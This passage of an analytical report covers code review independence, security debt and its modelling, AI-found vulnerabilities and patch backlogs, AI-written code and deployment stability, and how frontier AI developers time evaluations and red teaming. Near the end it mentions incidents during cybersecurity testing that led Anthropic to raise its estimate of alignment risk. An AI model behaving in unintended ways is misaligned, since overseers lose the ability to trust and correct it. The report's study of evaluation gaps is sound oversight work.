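Reviewers who know the code better can also be less independent. Meta later changed how it chose the extra reviewers, giving 35% of the weight to how much attention a person had paid to the author's earlier work and 25% to experience with the relevant files. In a second trial, with 5,372 changes, reviewers chosen the new way commented 10% more and approved 8% more changes than those chosen the old way. But authors did not abandon significantly more changes or make more of them low-risk. The new reviewers may have approved more because they understood the changes better, or because they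 were easier on people they knew.

Independent review matters most when the people making a change have a reason to release something they know is bad. A manager's bonus may depend on the launch date, or a programmer may want to divert payments to his own account. Segregation-of-duties rules are meant to prevent that kind of theft, and DORA agrees that nobody should control a change from start to finish. But code that diverts payments can run for months without counting as a failed deployment, so change fail rates are a poor test of those rules. DORA's surveys also can't show how well outside reviewers would perform if they had the knowledge, the time and the power to refuse a release, which is the case that matters most for outside testing of AI models.

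## What is security debt, and does faster release add to it?

Security debt is the security flaws that a company has yet to fix. It is growing by the most common measure. Faster release could add to it by introducing new flaws, or reduce it by getting fixes to users sooner. The available data don't measure either effect directly. A shortage of people to check and fix flaws fits the data better than faster release does, but the data don't prove either explanation.

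### From technical debt to security debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. Until then, the poor code slows the team's later work, which is the interest on the debt. The idea became known as technical debt.

Bloggers later applied the idea to security. Jarrett House North's *Technical Debt part II* (2008) describes a website whose "security debt" led to a kind of bankruptcy when attackers filled it with malware and Firefox began to block it. Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal developed the comparison in the security company's *A financial model for application security debt* (2011). A reply on the Shostack + Friends Blog (2011) distinguishes the debt's principal, which is the cost of fixing the flaws, from its interest, which is the cost of any breaches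 they lead to. The principal is fairly easy to estimate, but the interest may be nothing for years and then enormous.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as security debt. Kruke, Martini and colleagues interviewed 26 people at a group of software companies for *Defining Security Debt* (2024) and found that the industry had no generally accepted definition. They treat security debt as a kind of technical debt. But a widely used 2016 definition of technical debt, quoted in *Technical Debt Prioritization* (2019), limits the harm to a program's internal qualities, mainly how easy it is to maintain. That definition does not easily cover harm to customers whose data leak. Martinez, Quintano and colleagues reviewed 22 publications in *Security Debt* (2021) and concluded that the interest on security debt is added risk, whereas the interest on technical debt is extra maintenance work.

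The definitions also differ on whether anyone has to know about a flaw. Wysopal based security debt on latent vulnerabilities, meaning all those in the program, found or not. Martinez and colleagues likewise include shortcomings that nobody intended. Veracode now counts only known flaws that have gone unfixed for more than a year.

Suppose a programmer introduces a flaw into a shop's login page in 2023, and a scanner finds it in March 2026. The shop has been in debt since 2023 by Wysopal's definition, but by Veracode's current one, the flaw becomes debt only if it is still unrepaired in March 2027, a year after the scanner found it. A company that starts scanning its code more thoroughly can therefore see its measured debt rise a year later, even if its programs have become safer.

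### What do Veracode's data show?

Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) covers 1.6 million applications that customers and others had tested on the company's platform.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with flaws open for over a year | 74% | 82% |
| Organisations with critical flaws open for over a year | 50% | 60% |
| Applications with flaws open for over a year | 42% | 49% |
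| Applications with any flaw | 80% | 78% |
| Time until half of flaws are fixed | 252 days | 243 days |

A flaw is critical here if it is both severe and likely to be exploited. Most critical debt (66%) is in third-party code, although such code holds only 9% of all debt. Half of the flaws in third-party code are still open after 358 days. Fixing them can be risky, because updating one package may break another that depends on it. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a research review, also reports that teams put off security updates for fear of breaking their programs.

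The figure for organisations is the least informative, even though it sounds the most alarming. It depends on how many applications each organisation has. If half of all applications had security debt, spread at random, an organisation with three applications would have a seven in eight chance of having debt in at least one. An organisation that adds applications therefore becomes more likely to have debt somewhere, even if each application is as secure as before. The rise in the share of applications with debt, from 42% to 49%, is better evidence that debt is growing.

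Veracode sells scanning and repair tools, and it ends the report by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Its customers are not a random sample of software companies, and they may have changed between the two years. Veracode discloses that some customers scanned the wrong files, and when they scanned the right ones, thousands of flaws appeared to have been fixed at once. It removed these cases, the largest of which had made up over a tenth of all apparent fixes.

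The table shows that debt rose even though fewer applications had flaws and repairs got faster. These results are compatible because the share of applications with any flaw doesn't show how many flaws each one has. The 243 days is also a median, so it gives little indication of what happens to the flaws that take longest to fix.

### How do open flaws build up?

A simple model shows how the number of open flaws depends on how fast a company finds and fixes them. Let S be the number of open flaws, λ the number of new ones found per week, and k the share of open flaws that the company fixes per week. Then

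dS/dt = λ − kS.

The number of open flaws stops changing when flaws are fixed as fast as new ones appear. This happens at S = λ/k, where S is the number of open flaws, λ is the number of new flaws per week, and k is the fraction of open flaws fixed per week. If half of all flaws are fixed within 243 days, or 34.7 weeks, then k = ln 2/34.7, which is about 2% a week. With ten new flaws a week, the company ends up with about 10/0.02 = 500 open flaws.

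The share of flaws still open after a year is 2^(−365/243), or 35%, so about 177 of the 500 open flaws are more than a year old. If the company starts finding 20 flaws a week instead of ten, the backlog eventually doubles to about 1,000 open flaws, with about 354 more than a year old.

The number of flaws over a year old takes longer to rise. If the inflow doubles today, the total reaches about 820 flaws within a year, but none of the extra flaws is a year old yet, so the measured debt hasn't changed. For the same reason, flaws that scanners first found in 2026 can't explain the rise in debt in Veracode's 2026 report.

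In Veracode's data, old flaws are much more common than a constant fix rate would imply.

| Time since discovery | Still open at a constant fix rate | Still open in Veracode's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35% | 42% |
| 2 years | 12% | 28% |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 10% |

Companies fix 58% of flaws in the first year but only a third of the remaining ones in the second. The rate may drop because companies fix the easy or urgent flaws first, or because nobody maintains some applications.

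Splitting the flaws into two groups reproduces this pattern well. Suppose 44% of flaws have a half-life of three months and the other 56% have a half-life of two years. With ten new flaws a week, the company ends up with about 925 open flaws, 600 of them over a year old. The simpler model has almost the same median but predicts less than a third as much debt.

The two-group version can also explain how repairs could get faster without reducing debt. If the company fixed the easy flaws twice as fast, the overall median repair time would fall by about two and a half months, but the number of year-old flaws would fall by only about 1%, because nearly all of them come from the slow group.

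Both versions assume that a company with twice as many open flaws fixes twice as many each week, but its programmers may not have the time. If they can fix at most 12 flaws a week and scanners find 20, the backlog grows by eight a week, or more than 400 a year, and never levels off. A safety review team that receives more requests than it can handle has the same problem.

### How does release speed change the number of open flaws?

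Releasing faster may raise λ, the inflow of new flaws, because programmers may write more code in total or check it less carefully. In Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood's *Security Debt in Practice* (2025), some of the 22 practitioners interviewed put delivery speed ahead of security, while others consistently prioritized security. Tight deadlines are a frequent explanation in the earlier research that Boufaied and colleagues review, but a lack of security awareness is the most common one.

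A team can face a tight deadline even if it releases rarely. If it releases once a year, it may rush an unsafe feature because the next release is 12 months away. A team that releases weekly can hold the feature back for a week. Interviews about deadlines therefore don't show whether releasing more often adds flaws.

Releasing more often also gets finished fixes to users sooner. A fix finished at a random time waits half the release interval on average, which is 3.5 days on a weekly cycle and 45 days on a 90-day cycle. If a company finishes ten fixes a week, about five are waiting at any time on the weekly cycle and about 64 on the 90-day cycle.

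Moving from the 90-day cycle to the weekly one would therefore remove about 59 open flaws. In the simple model with 500 other open flaws, a 12% rise in the inflow would cancel that benefit. In the two-group version, a 6% rise would be enough. Faster release would still help if it raised the inflow by less than that, but nobody in these studies measured its effect on the inflow.

The calculation assumes that each fix goes into the next release and that users install it immediately. Firefox's fixes waited a median of 104 days on a six-week cycle because they had to pass through several test channels first. Companies also tend to release urgent fixes outside the normal schedule, so a shorter cycle helps less with the most dangerous flaws.

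A release may also leave some finished fixes behind. Omelchenko (2026), in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, gives the average wait as

T/2 + T(1 − α)/α,

where T is the number of days between releases and α is the share of waiting fixes that each release includes. A monthly release that includes only half of them gives an average wait of 15 + 30 = 45 days. That is as long as with a 90-day cycle that includes every fix. A company gains nothing from releasing three times as often if testing or approval holds back half of its fixes each time.

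Omelchenko mainly argues that average repair times can hide the effect of the release calendar. He models a company whose attackers adapt to its defences, and calculates how much pressure it can withstand before it falls further behind with each release. He then compares calendars that share an average wait of 30 days with a steady flow of fixes.

| Release calendar | Reduction in the pressure the company can withstand |
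|---|---|
| Every 15 days | 1.3% |
| Every 30 days | 5.2% |
| Every 60 days | 17.4% |

In the model, long gaps do more harm because defences stay fixed while attackers adapt. The model's inputs are invented, and the result for the 60-day calendar falls to about 12% under some assumptions about how quickly attackers respond. The paper gives a reason to prefer shorter gaps, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much they would help a real company.

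Very frequent releases can also make flaws harder to find before attackers do. Geer and Wysopal (2013) point out in *Security Debt* that if a company releases more than once a week, outside testers can't finish before the next version appears, so their results always describe an old one. The company then knows less about its debt, even if the debt is no larger. Geer and Wysopal accept, however, that a company may also change its code too often for attackers to keep up.

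### Why did known flaws surge in 2026?

The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

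Much of the surge in known flaws appears to come from old code. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research unit, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through that code. The number of known flaws can therefore rise even if companies don't change how fast they release software or how carefully they write it. If a program contains 5,000 undiscovered flaws and researchers find 10% of them a year instead of 2%, they will find 500 a year instead of 100. Under Veracode's definition, any of these flaws that the company hasn't fixed a year later add to its debt. Under Wysopal's original definition, finding flaws doesn't add to the debt, and fixing them reduces it.

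Attackers also exploited more flaws in 2026, though estimates of the increase vary. VulnCheck reports that the exploited share stayed at about 1.4%, which implies the number roughly doubled along with the total. Talos found that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*).

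Google's researchers also think attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of a program to find what the patch repaired. Releasing a fix quickly would then protect users who install it but put those who don't at greater risk. For a company that uses other people's software, installing updates promptly may matter more than how often the developer releases them.

### How many of the flaws that AI finds get fixed?

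Anthropic's public records show a large gap between finding flaws and fixing them. Since April 2026, the company's Project Glasswing has given selected partners access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and reports what it finds to the volunteers or companies that maintain them. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard.

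| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages don't follow on exactly from one another, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review.

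VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports far fewer repairs, with only 217 flaws fixed and only 15 of those since September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. But the 217 are just the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of individual findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two records and found that the 217 are part of the 629. The ledger marks only about a third of the patched flaws as fixed, so the figure of 15 is probably far too low as well.

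Comparing repairs with all 37,966 findings is also misleading, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Of the flaws that Anthropic reported, maintainers had patched about 12%. In May the dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Repairs sped up over the summer, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

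Some of those reports don't need a patch. VulnCheck says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity. Many other reports were recent, so maintainers had had little time to respond. The 12% describes a growing backlog at one point in time, and more of these flaws will probably get patches.

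The biggest delay comes before most maintainers hear of a flaw. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck, and that it and its partners have confirmed flaws they lack the capacity to report. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic offers maintainers regular scans, and some projects have asked for the results without prior review. Those projects get reports sooner but have to check the findings themselves.

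AI could also help maintainers fix more flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that maintainers benefit most from output they can turn into a release, such as a small test that reproduces the flaw and a proposed patch. Maintainers also have an advantage over attackers, because they have the full set of tests and the authority to change the program.

### Is release speed or repair capacity the cause?

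Veracode blames the growth in debt partly on faster releases, along with more scanning, more complex software and limited capacity to fix flaws. But its report doesn't measure how often any application is released, so it can't show whether applications with frequent releases have more old flaws, let alone whether the releases caused them.

The data may also miss the main benefit of fast release, which is that fixes reach users sooner. Veracode counts a flaw as fixed once a later scan no longer finds it, which may happen before the repaired version is released. A company that moved from a 90-day release cycle to a weekly one could get its fixes out 41 days sooner on average, yet its repair times in Veracode's report might not change.

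Even so, release intervals are unlikely to explain most of the delay. If every company released every 90 days and Veracode counted the wait for the next release, that wait would average 45 days, less than a fifth of the 243-day median. It would be an even smaller share for flaws that stay open for five years. Most of the delay probably comes before a fix is ready, while companies decide whether to repair the flaw and then do the work.

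Microsoft's experience shows that a company can fix many more flaws without releasing more often. It publishes most of its security fixes once a month. Before June 2026, each release fixed about 100 flaws on average, by Talos's count, and the October release fixed 1,415. The monthly schedule evidently hadn't limited the number of fixes, although few companies have Microsoft's resources.

Anthropic's records are the clearest evidence of a capacity shortage, because the company says directly that it can't review and report flaws as fast as its models find them. But the records cover only open-source projects during an unusual surge, so they may not explain why ordinary companies leave flaws open for years.

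Veracode's figures on "fix capacity" don't settle that question, because they show only the share of flaws fixed each month. Veracode puts that share at around 10% for the median organisation, although the median of the nine values in its chart of applications is 4.4%. The share could be low because programmers had no time, because managers preferred new features, or because the company judged the flaws harmless or stopped maintaining the program. Hiring more programmers would reduce the debt in the first case but might do nothing in the others.

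Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same applications before and after they changed their release schedule. For each flaw, they would need the dates when a programmer introduced it, someone found it, repair work began, the repair was ready and users received it. A company can do the same with its own records. If most of the delay comes before repair work begins, releasing more often will do little to reduce its security debt. If finished repairs wait weeks for release, a shorter release cycle is probably the easiest improvement it can make.

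## Has AI-written code changed the relation between speed and stability?

AI lets programmers produce much more code, often before their companies have enough tests and reviewers to check it. Its adoption is therefore a useful test of DORA's claim that speed and stability go together. In DORA's latest survey, people who had adopted AI more fully reported faster delivery but less stable deployments, so speed can evidently rise without stability. Company records show that code review is under strain, but only some of them show changes failing more often.

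Good tests could explain why fast teams were stable in the older surveys, but AI raised output without necessarily improving the tests first. If speed itself made teams more stable, regardless of their practices, instability should have fallen as AI spread. But if good practices produce both speed and stability, more output with the same practices should lead to more failures.

### What did DORA's surveys find?

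In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. By 2025, more AI adoption was associated with more throughput, but still with more instability.

Because 90% of respondents in 2025 used AI at work, DORA measured how fully they had adopted it. It combined their answers about the previous three months: how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted the quality of its output, and how often they used it when they had a problem to solve. It then estimated how the answers of two people with the same traits, environment and processes would differ if one had adopted AI more fully.

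Including trust in the score makes the result harder to interpret. Programmers who trust AI's output may check it less, so the extra instability could come from poor checking rather than from heavy use. A programmer who used AI constantly but distrusted it would get a middle score, and the survey can't show whether such people avoid the extra instability.

It is also unclear whether the effect on instability shrank between the two surveys, because DORA reported percentages in 2024 and standardised effects in 2025. Standardised effects express a difference relative to how much people's answers vary. In 2025, the effect on instability was the second largest of the ten that DORA measured, after the effect on individual effectiveness.

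The throughput result may be less reliable than the instability result, because people can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. DORA cites a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI tools slowed developers by 19% but the developers believed they had become 20% more efficient. People who trust AI have little reason to exaggerate its failures, so their reports of more instability are stronger evidence.

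DORA's summer 2025 survey is already dated. In it, 61% of respondents never used AI as an agent that works largely unsupervised, and most used it for chat or to complete lines of code. Since DORA ran no survey in 2026, it has no comparable figures for teams that use AI to write most of their code.

### Is the instability temporary?

DORA thinks AI mainly helps individuals, while stability depends on the system around them, including tests, deployment tools and approval steps. According to DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), more code can overwhelm deployment pipelines and manual review. DORA calls the extra work of checking AI's output a "verification tax" and expects instability to rise temporarily while organisations adapt. Harvey told TechTarget it was no surprise that throughput improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes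 second.

Stephens had explained the 2024 results similarly, saying that the industry had sped up the wrong step, an explanation quoted again in a RedMonk article (2025). If changes already wait days for review, writing them faster only makes the queue longer.

These explanations are plausible, but the surveys don't test them. DORA acknowledged in 2025 that its data couldn't show why throughput had improved and instability hadn't. It also considered the possibility that the practices it recommends may no longer be enough. By then, instability had accompanied AI adoption in two consecutive surveys, so calling it temporary is a prediction.

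DORA found no evidence that instability did less damage to product performance, burnout and other outcomes among people who had adopted AI more fully. This finding does not support the argument, made by some people, that more failures are acceptable if AI also helps teams repair them quickly.

### Have incidents really tripled?

The most alarming figures come from Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work and AI spending. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* uses two years of automatically recorded data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares the periods when each organisation used AI least and most.

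| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Changes merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per merged change | +242.7% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Changes merged without any review | +31.3% |

Merging a change means adding it to the shared code, which usually happens before deployment. Faros defines incidents as outages, security events and system failures that reach users, so its incident measure is broader than the change fail rate.

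The first three figures are hard to reconcile. If incidents rose by 57.9% and the same developers each merged 16.2% more changes, incidents per change would rise by about 36%. A 242.7% rise in incidents per change would require total merged changes to fall by more than half.

The way Faros averages its data might explain the gap. Suppose incidents per 1,000 changes rise from 50 to 55 at one company and from 1 to 6 at another. The increases are 10% and 500%, which average 255%, although each company has only five more incidents per 1,000 changes. Faros doesn't explain in its summary how it calculated the figure. One of the summary's headings also describes the result as a tripled probability of an incident, but the text under it corrects this to a ratio.

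The increase in monthly incidents is easier to interpret, but AI may not have caused all of it. AI use has grown quickly, so a company's period of highest use usually comes after its period of lowest use. In between, the company may have gained customers, launched more services or started recording incidents more carefully.

Faros also disputes DORA's view that strong engineering practices protect teams from AI's drawbacks. It reports that organisations with mature practices deteriorated like everyone else. If so, teams can't rely on good practices to keep them stable as they speed up. But the summary gives no figures for this comparison, so the finding is weak evidence against DORA's view.

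### Which of these figures are DORA's?

Several of Faros's numbers have been misattributed to DORA, which can make it look as though a survey and company records independently reached the same result. Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026* credits DORA's 2025 report with finding that developers who use AI daily complete 21% more tasks and merge 98% more changes. Those figures come from Faros's 2025 report. DORA's chapter on the effects of AI reports links between survey answers, not counts of merged changes. Insoftex's report also says DORA had more than 39,000 respondents, but it had nearly 5,000.

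The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) cites DORA's report on financial returns as the source for the 242% rise in incidents per change, but the figure does not appear in version 2026.1 of that report.

The post also lists a rise in the change fail rate from 5% to 6% as one of the report's results. InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) correctly explains that DORA chose those numbers as sample inputs for a calculator. The sample company increases its deployments from 50 to 56 a year, so its failures rise from 2.5 to about 3.4. At four hours per failure and $100,000 per hour, the extra downtime costs $344,000. The example shows how small rises in speed and failure rate can together produce a third more failures, but it is not evidence that either rise occurred.

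### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence of stable quality comes from one software company, whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of changes each engineer merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of its changes to AI.

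The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and accounted for other trends by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. They estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. The range is wide because much of the increase happened for everyone at once, which could be due to better models or to other changes at the company.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, grew in number but fell slightly as a share of all changes. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all changes per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

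Reverts are also a weak measure of harm. A programmer who finds a fault can fix it instead of undoing the change, and AI makes fixes quicker to write, so the share of changes that are reverted could fall even if faults became more common. Unnoticed faults, including security flaws, don't lead to reverts either.

Less reassuringly, bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.1 for new features. The extra fixes may have dealt with old bugs that programmers finally had time for, or with new ones in AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no data from the company's bug tracker. They found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out more defects, incidents or maintenance problems.

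They also consider the company an unusually favourable case. It paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. In repositories created before 2022, output rose by only about 12%, which could have been due to chance.

### Why do the records disagree?

The measurement firm DX has data from more companies, which show no clear change in either direction. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* covers more than 500 organisations that use DX's platform. Over four quarters to mid-2026, the median number of merged changes per engineer, adjusted for complexity, rose by 37%. Deployment frequency also rose in most groups of companies. Change fail rates became more volatile, and some rose or fell by as much as three percentage points, against a benchmark of 4%.

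Such swings can happen by chance. A company with 100 deployments in a quarter and a true failure rate of 4% would have seven or more failures about 11% of the time. Reock notes that failure rates fluctuated before AI, but says AI has made the swings larger. DX no longer has a comparison group to test this, since nearly every company now uses AI. DX's summary says "many" organisations reached the three-point range, while the main text calls them new outliers.

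| Source | Change in speed | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, 2025 survey | Higher throughput with more AI adoption | More instability |
| Faros, many organisations | 16% more merged changes per developer | 58% more incidents a month |
| He and colleagues, one company | 109% more changes per developer | Slightly lower share of reverts |
| Reock, over 500 organisations | 37% more merged changes per engineer | Failure rates more volatile, in both directions |

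The three sources disagree partly because they measure different things, so all three could be right about the same company. If a faulty change causes an outage and an engineer repairs it with new code, Faros counts an incident, DX should count a failed deployment, and He and colleagues count no revert.

The samples differ too. The company that doubled its output may have had better tests than the average Faros customer. Faros and DX both sell tools for managing the problems they describe, and their customers chose to pay for such tools. Their data may still be right, but He and colleagues describe their method in much more detail, so their result is easier to check.

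None of these studies tests whether smaller releases are safer, because AI seems to have made changes larger. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and DX found that change size nearly doubled. More failures under these conditions would be evidence against producing more code with the same checks, but wouldn't show that splitting a fixed amount of code into smaller releases is harmful.

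### Is review now the limiting step?

The records are more consistent about review than about failures. At the company that doubled its output, the number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers by only 1.5. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

| Out of every 100 changes before, and 310 after | Before | After |
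|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but about nine times as many were merged without human review. Much of the extra human review was approval without comment.

Faros's data also show longer reviews and more unreviewed changes, which suggests that reviewers are overloaded. Developers surveyed by DX rated review turnaround worse than before. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by the toolmaker JetBrains in which teams describe similar pressure.

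This is fairly strong evidence that human review limits how much AI-written code a company can check carefully, but much weaker evidence that a shortage of review causes failures. Faros doesn't show that the unreviewed changes caused the incidents. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review became less common and the share of reverts didn't rise, though changes could easily do damage without being reverted. Earlier research on Qt and Chrome also found no direct link between closer review and fewer faults.

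Testing may also be a bottleneck, since DX reports that builds and tests now take longer. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that after its monthly merged changes more than doubled, Spotify looked beyond code review and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity.

AI reviewers could relieve the shortage if they find the faults that matter. They may also miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code, especially if both rely on the same model. A company could test this by randomly assigning changes of similar risk to human review, AI review or both, then counting the incidents each group causes. Until it has results, it can follow He and colleagues' advice to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, perhaps using risk scores like Meta's, instead of skipping reviews when the queue gets long.

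## How do AI developers schedule evaluations and red teaming around releases?

OpenAI and Anthropic each released or changed a model every few weeks for much of 2026. They test a model most thoroughly when they think it may be more capable than any they have tested before, and do lighter checks on the rest. Neither company's published framework sets a minimum testing time, and executives at both companies make the final decision. Most new laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) cover what developers must publish or report but let them decide how long to test.

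### How often do OpenAI and Anthropic release models?

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes to the models in ChatGPT and related products. The table gives the main changes from January to July 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 22 January | New system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational |
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model |
| 10 February | Update to GPT-5.2 Instant's style and quality |
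| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| 16 March | Update to GPT-5.3 Instant's tone |
| 18 March | GPT-5.4 mini |
| 28 May | Update to GPT-5.5 Instant's style and quality |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Four of these changes came within 16 days in March. The list leaves out some releases, including GPT-5.5, which came two months before GPT-5.6, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. The pace continued in the autumn. OpenAI's newsroom page, *Safety*, dates GPT-6 Cyber to 5 November, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* dates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to 18 November.

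OpenAI also changes settings that affect how a model behaves. On 10 January it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two settings, and accidentally did the same at a third. It corrected the mistake 25 days later.

Anthropic released seven models from June to October, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out in June, and Anthropic dates Sonnet 5 to 30 June and Opus 5 to 24 July. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5 followed in September, and Haiku 5.5 in October.

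Both companies therefore practise rapid release, though much more slowly than an online shop that deploys twice a day. If a full evaluation took three months and covered one model at a time, Anthropic could have completed only one or two in that period. It has to test models in parallel, test them before they are finished, or test some of them less.

### How long do testers get?

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with the six months testers had before GPT-4's release in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

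The newspaper relied on people's accounts rather than a log of who had access and when. But OpenAI defended shorter testing in its reply instead of denying it, so the testing periods probably did shrink.

Whether the shorter testing period made testing worse depends on what the extra months had been used for. Automation can cut the time needed to run a set of questions from a week of a team's work to an hour without making the test worse. It helps much less with a danger nobody has written a test for. If testers had the same small chance of discovering such a danger each day, and took 60 days on average, they would have an 11% chance of discovering it within a week and a 95% chance within six months.

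Automated tests also become less informative over time. Before releasing Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, OpenAI ran it on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100%. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI then built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Building new tests adds time to evaluations, and developers need them most often when their models are improving fastest.

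At least one model after GPT-4 had a long test period. In a reply published in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says more than 100 outside red teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release in 2024. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. But they tested successive snapshots, so they didn't spend all those months on the model that users received.

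Whether an early snapshot is an adequate substitute for the finished model depends on the test. A snapshot can be a good guide to what a model is able to do, and Anthropic preferred one without refusal training for some of its tests of Fable 5.1. It is a poor guide to how the finished model will treat users, because the last rounds of training can change that. A tester who spent two months on a snapshot could have good evidence about the model's weapons capabilities but almost none about whether the finished model will flatter users.

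Companies rarely have to disclose how much time testers get. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework requires the company to give testers a minimum number of days or to publish how many they had, so it is unclear whether test periods have kept shrinking since 2025, or whether outside testers now get more time with the final version.

### What triggers a full evaluation?

A developer can decide when to repeat its full tests based on how capable the model is, how much computing power went into it, how long ago the last tests were, or how people will use it. Most developers' policies cover the timing of tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it as a common feature, including tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

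Some early policies set fixed thresholds for when to test models. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

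The time limits were meant to catch gradual change. If ten updates each make a model slightly better at chemistry, none of them may look important enough to test, but together they could make the model dangerous.

Anthropic now relies more on judgement. The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July with OpenAI's rules. Those rules come from the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties.

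| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Every new model | System card | Standard set of evaluations before deployment, for models the framework covers |
| Much more capable model | Published risk analysis | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" |
| Compute | No trigger | Legal compute thresholds help decide which models the framework covers |
| Elapsed time | Risk Report on all public models every 3–6 months | Decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models |
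| Use inside the company | Published analysis within 30 days of finding that a model could pose significantly more risk | Covers some risks from internal use |
| Serious incident | No separate trigger | Can require a new assessment and an updated report |
| Lighter check | Models below the frontier | Updated models, if OpenAI chooses |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership |

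Anthropic's Risk Reports don't delay individual releases, because the company publishes them on a separate schedule. Each report covers the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months. In the meantime, it would have a system card, and a separate analysis if Anthropic judged it significantly more capable than earlier models.

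The periodic report helps with gradual change because it has to cover every public model, however little the latest one differs from the one before. It also lets Anthropic revise a judgement when no model has changed. In its August 2026 report, the company raised its estimate of alignment risk (the risk that a model behaves in ways Anthropic didn't intend) from very low to low because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity testing.

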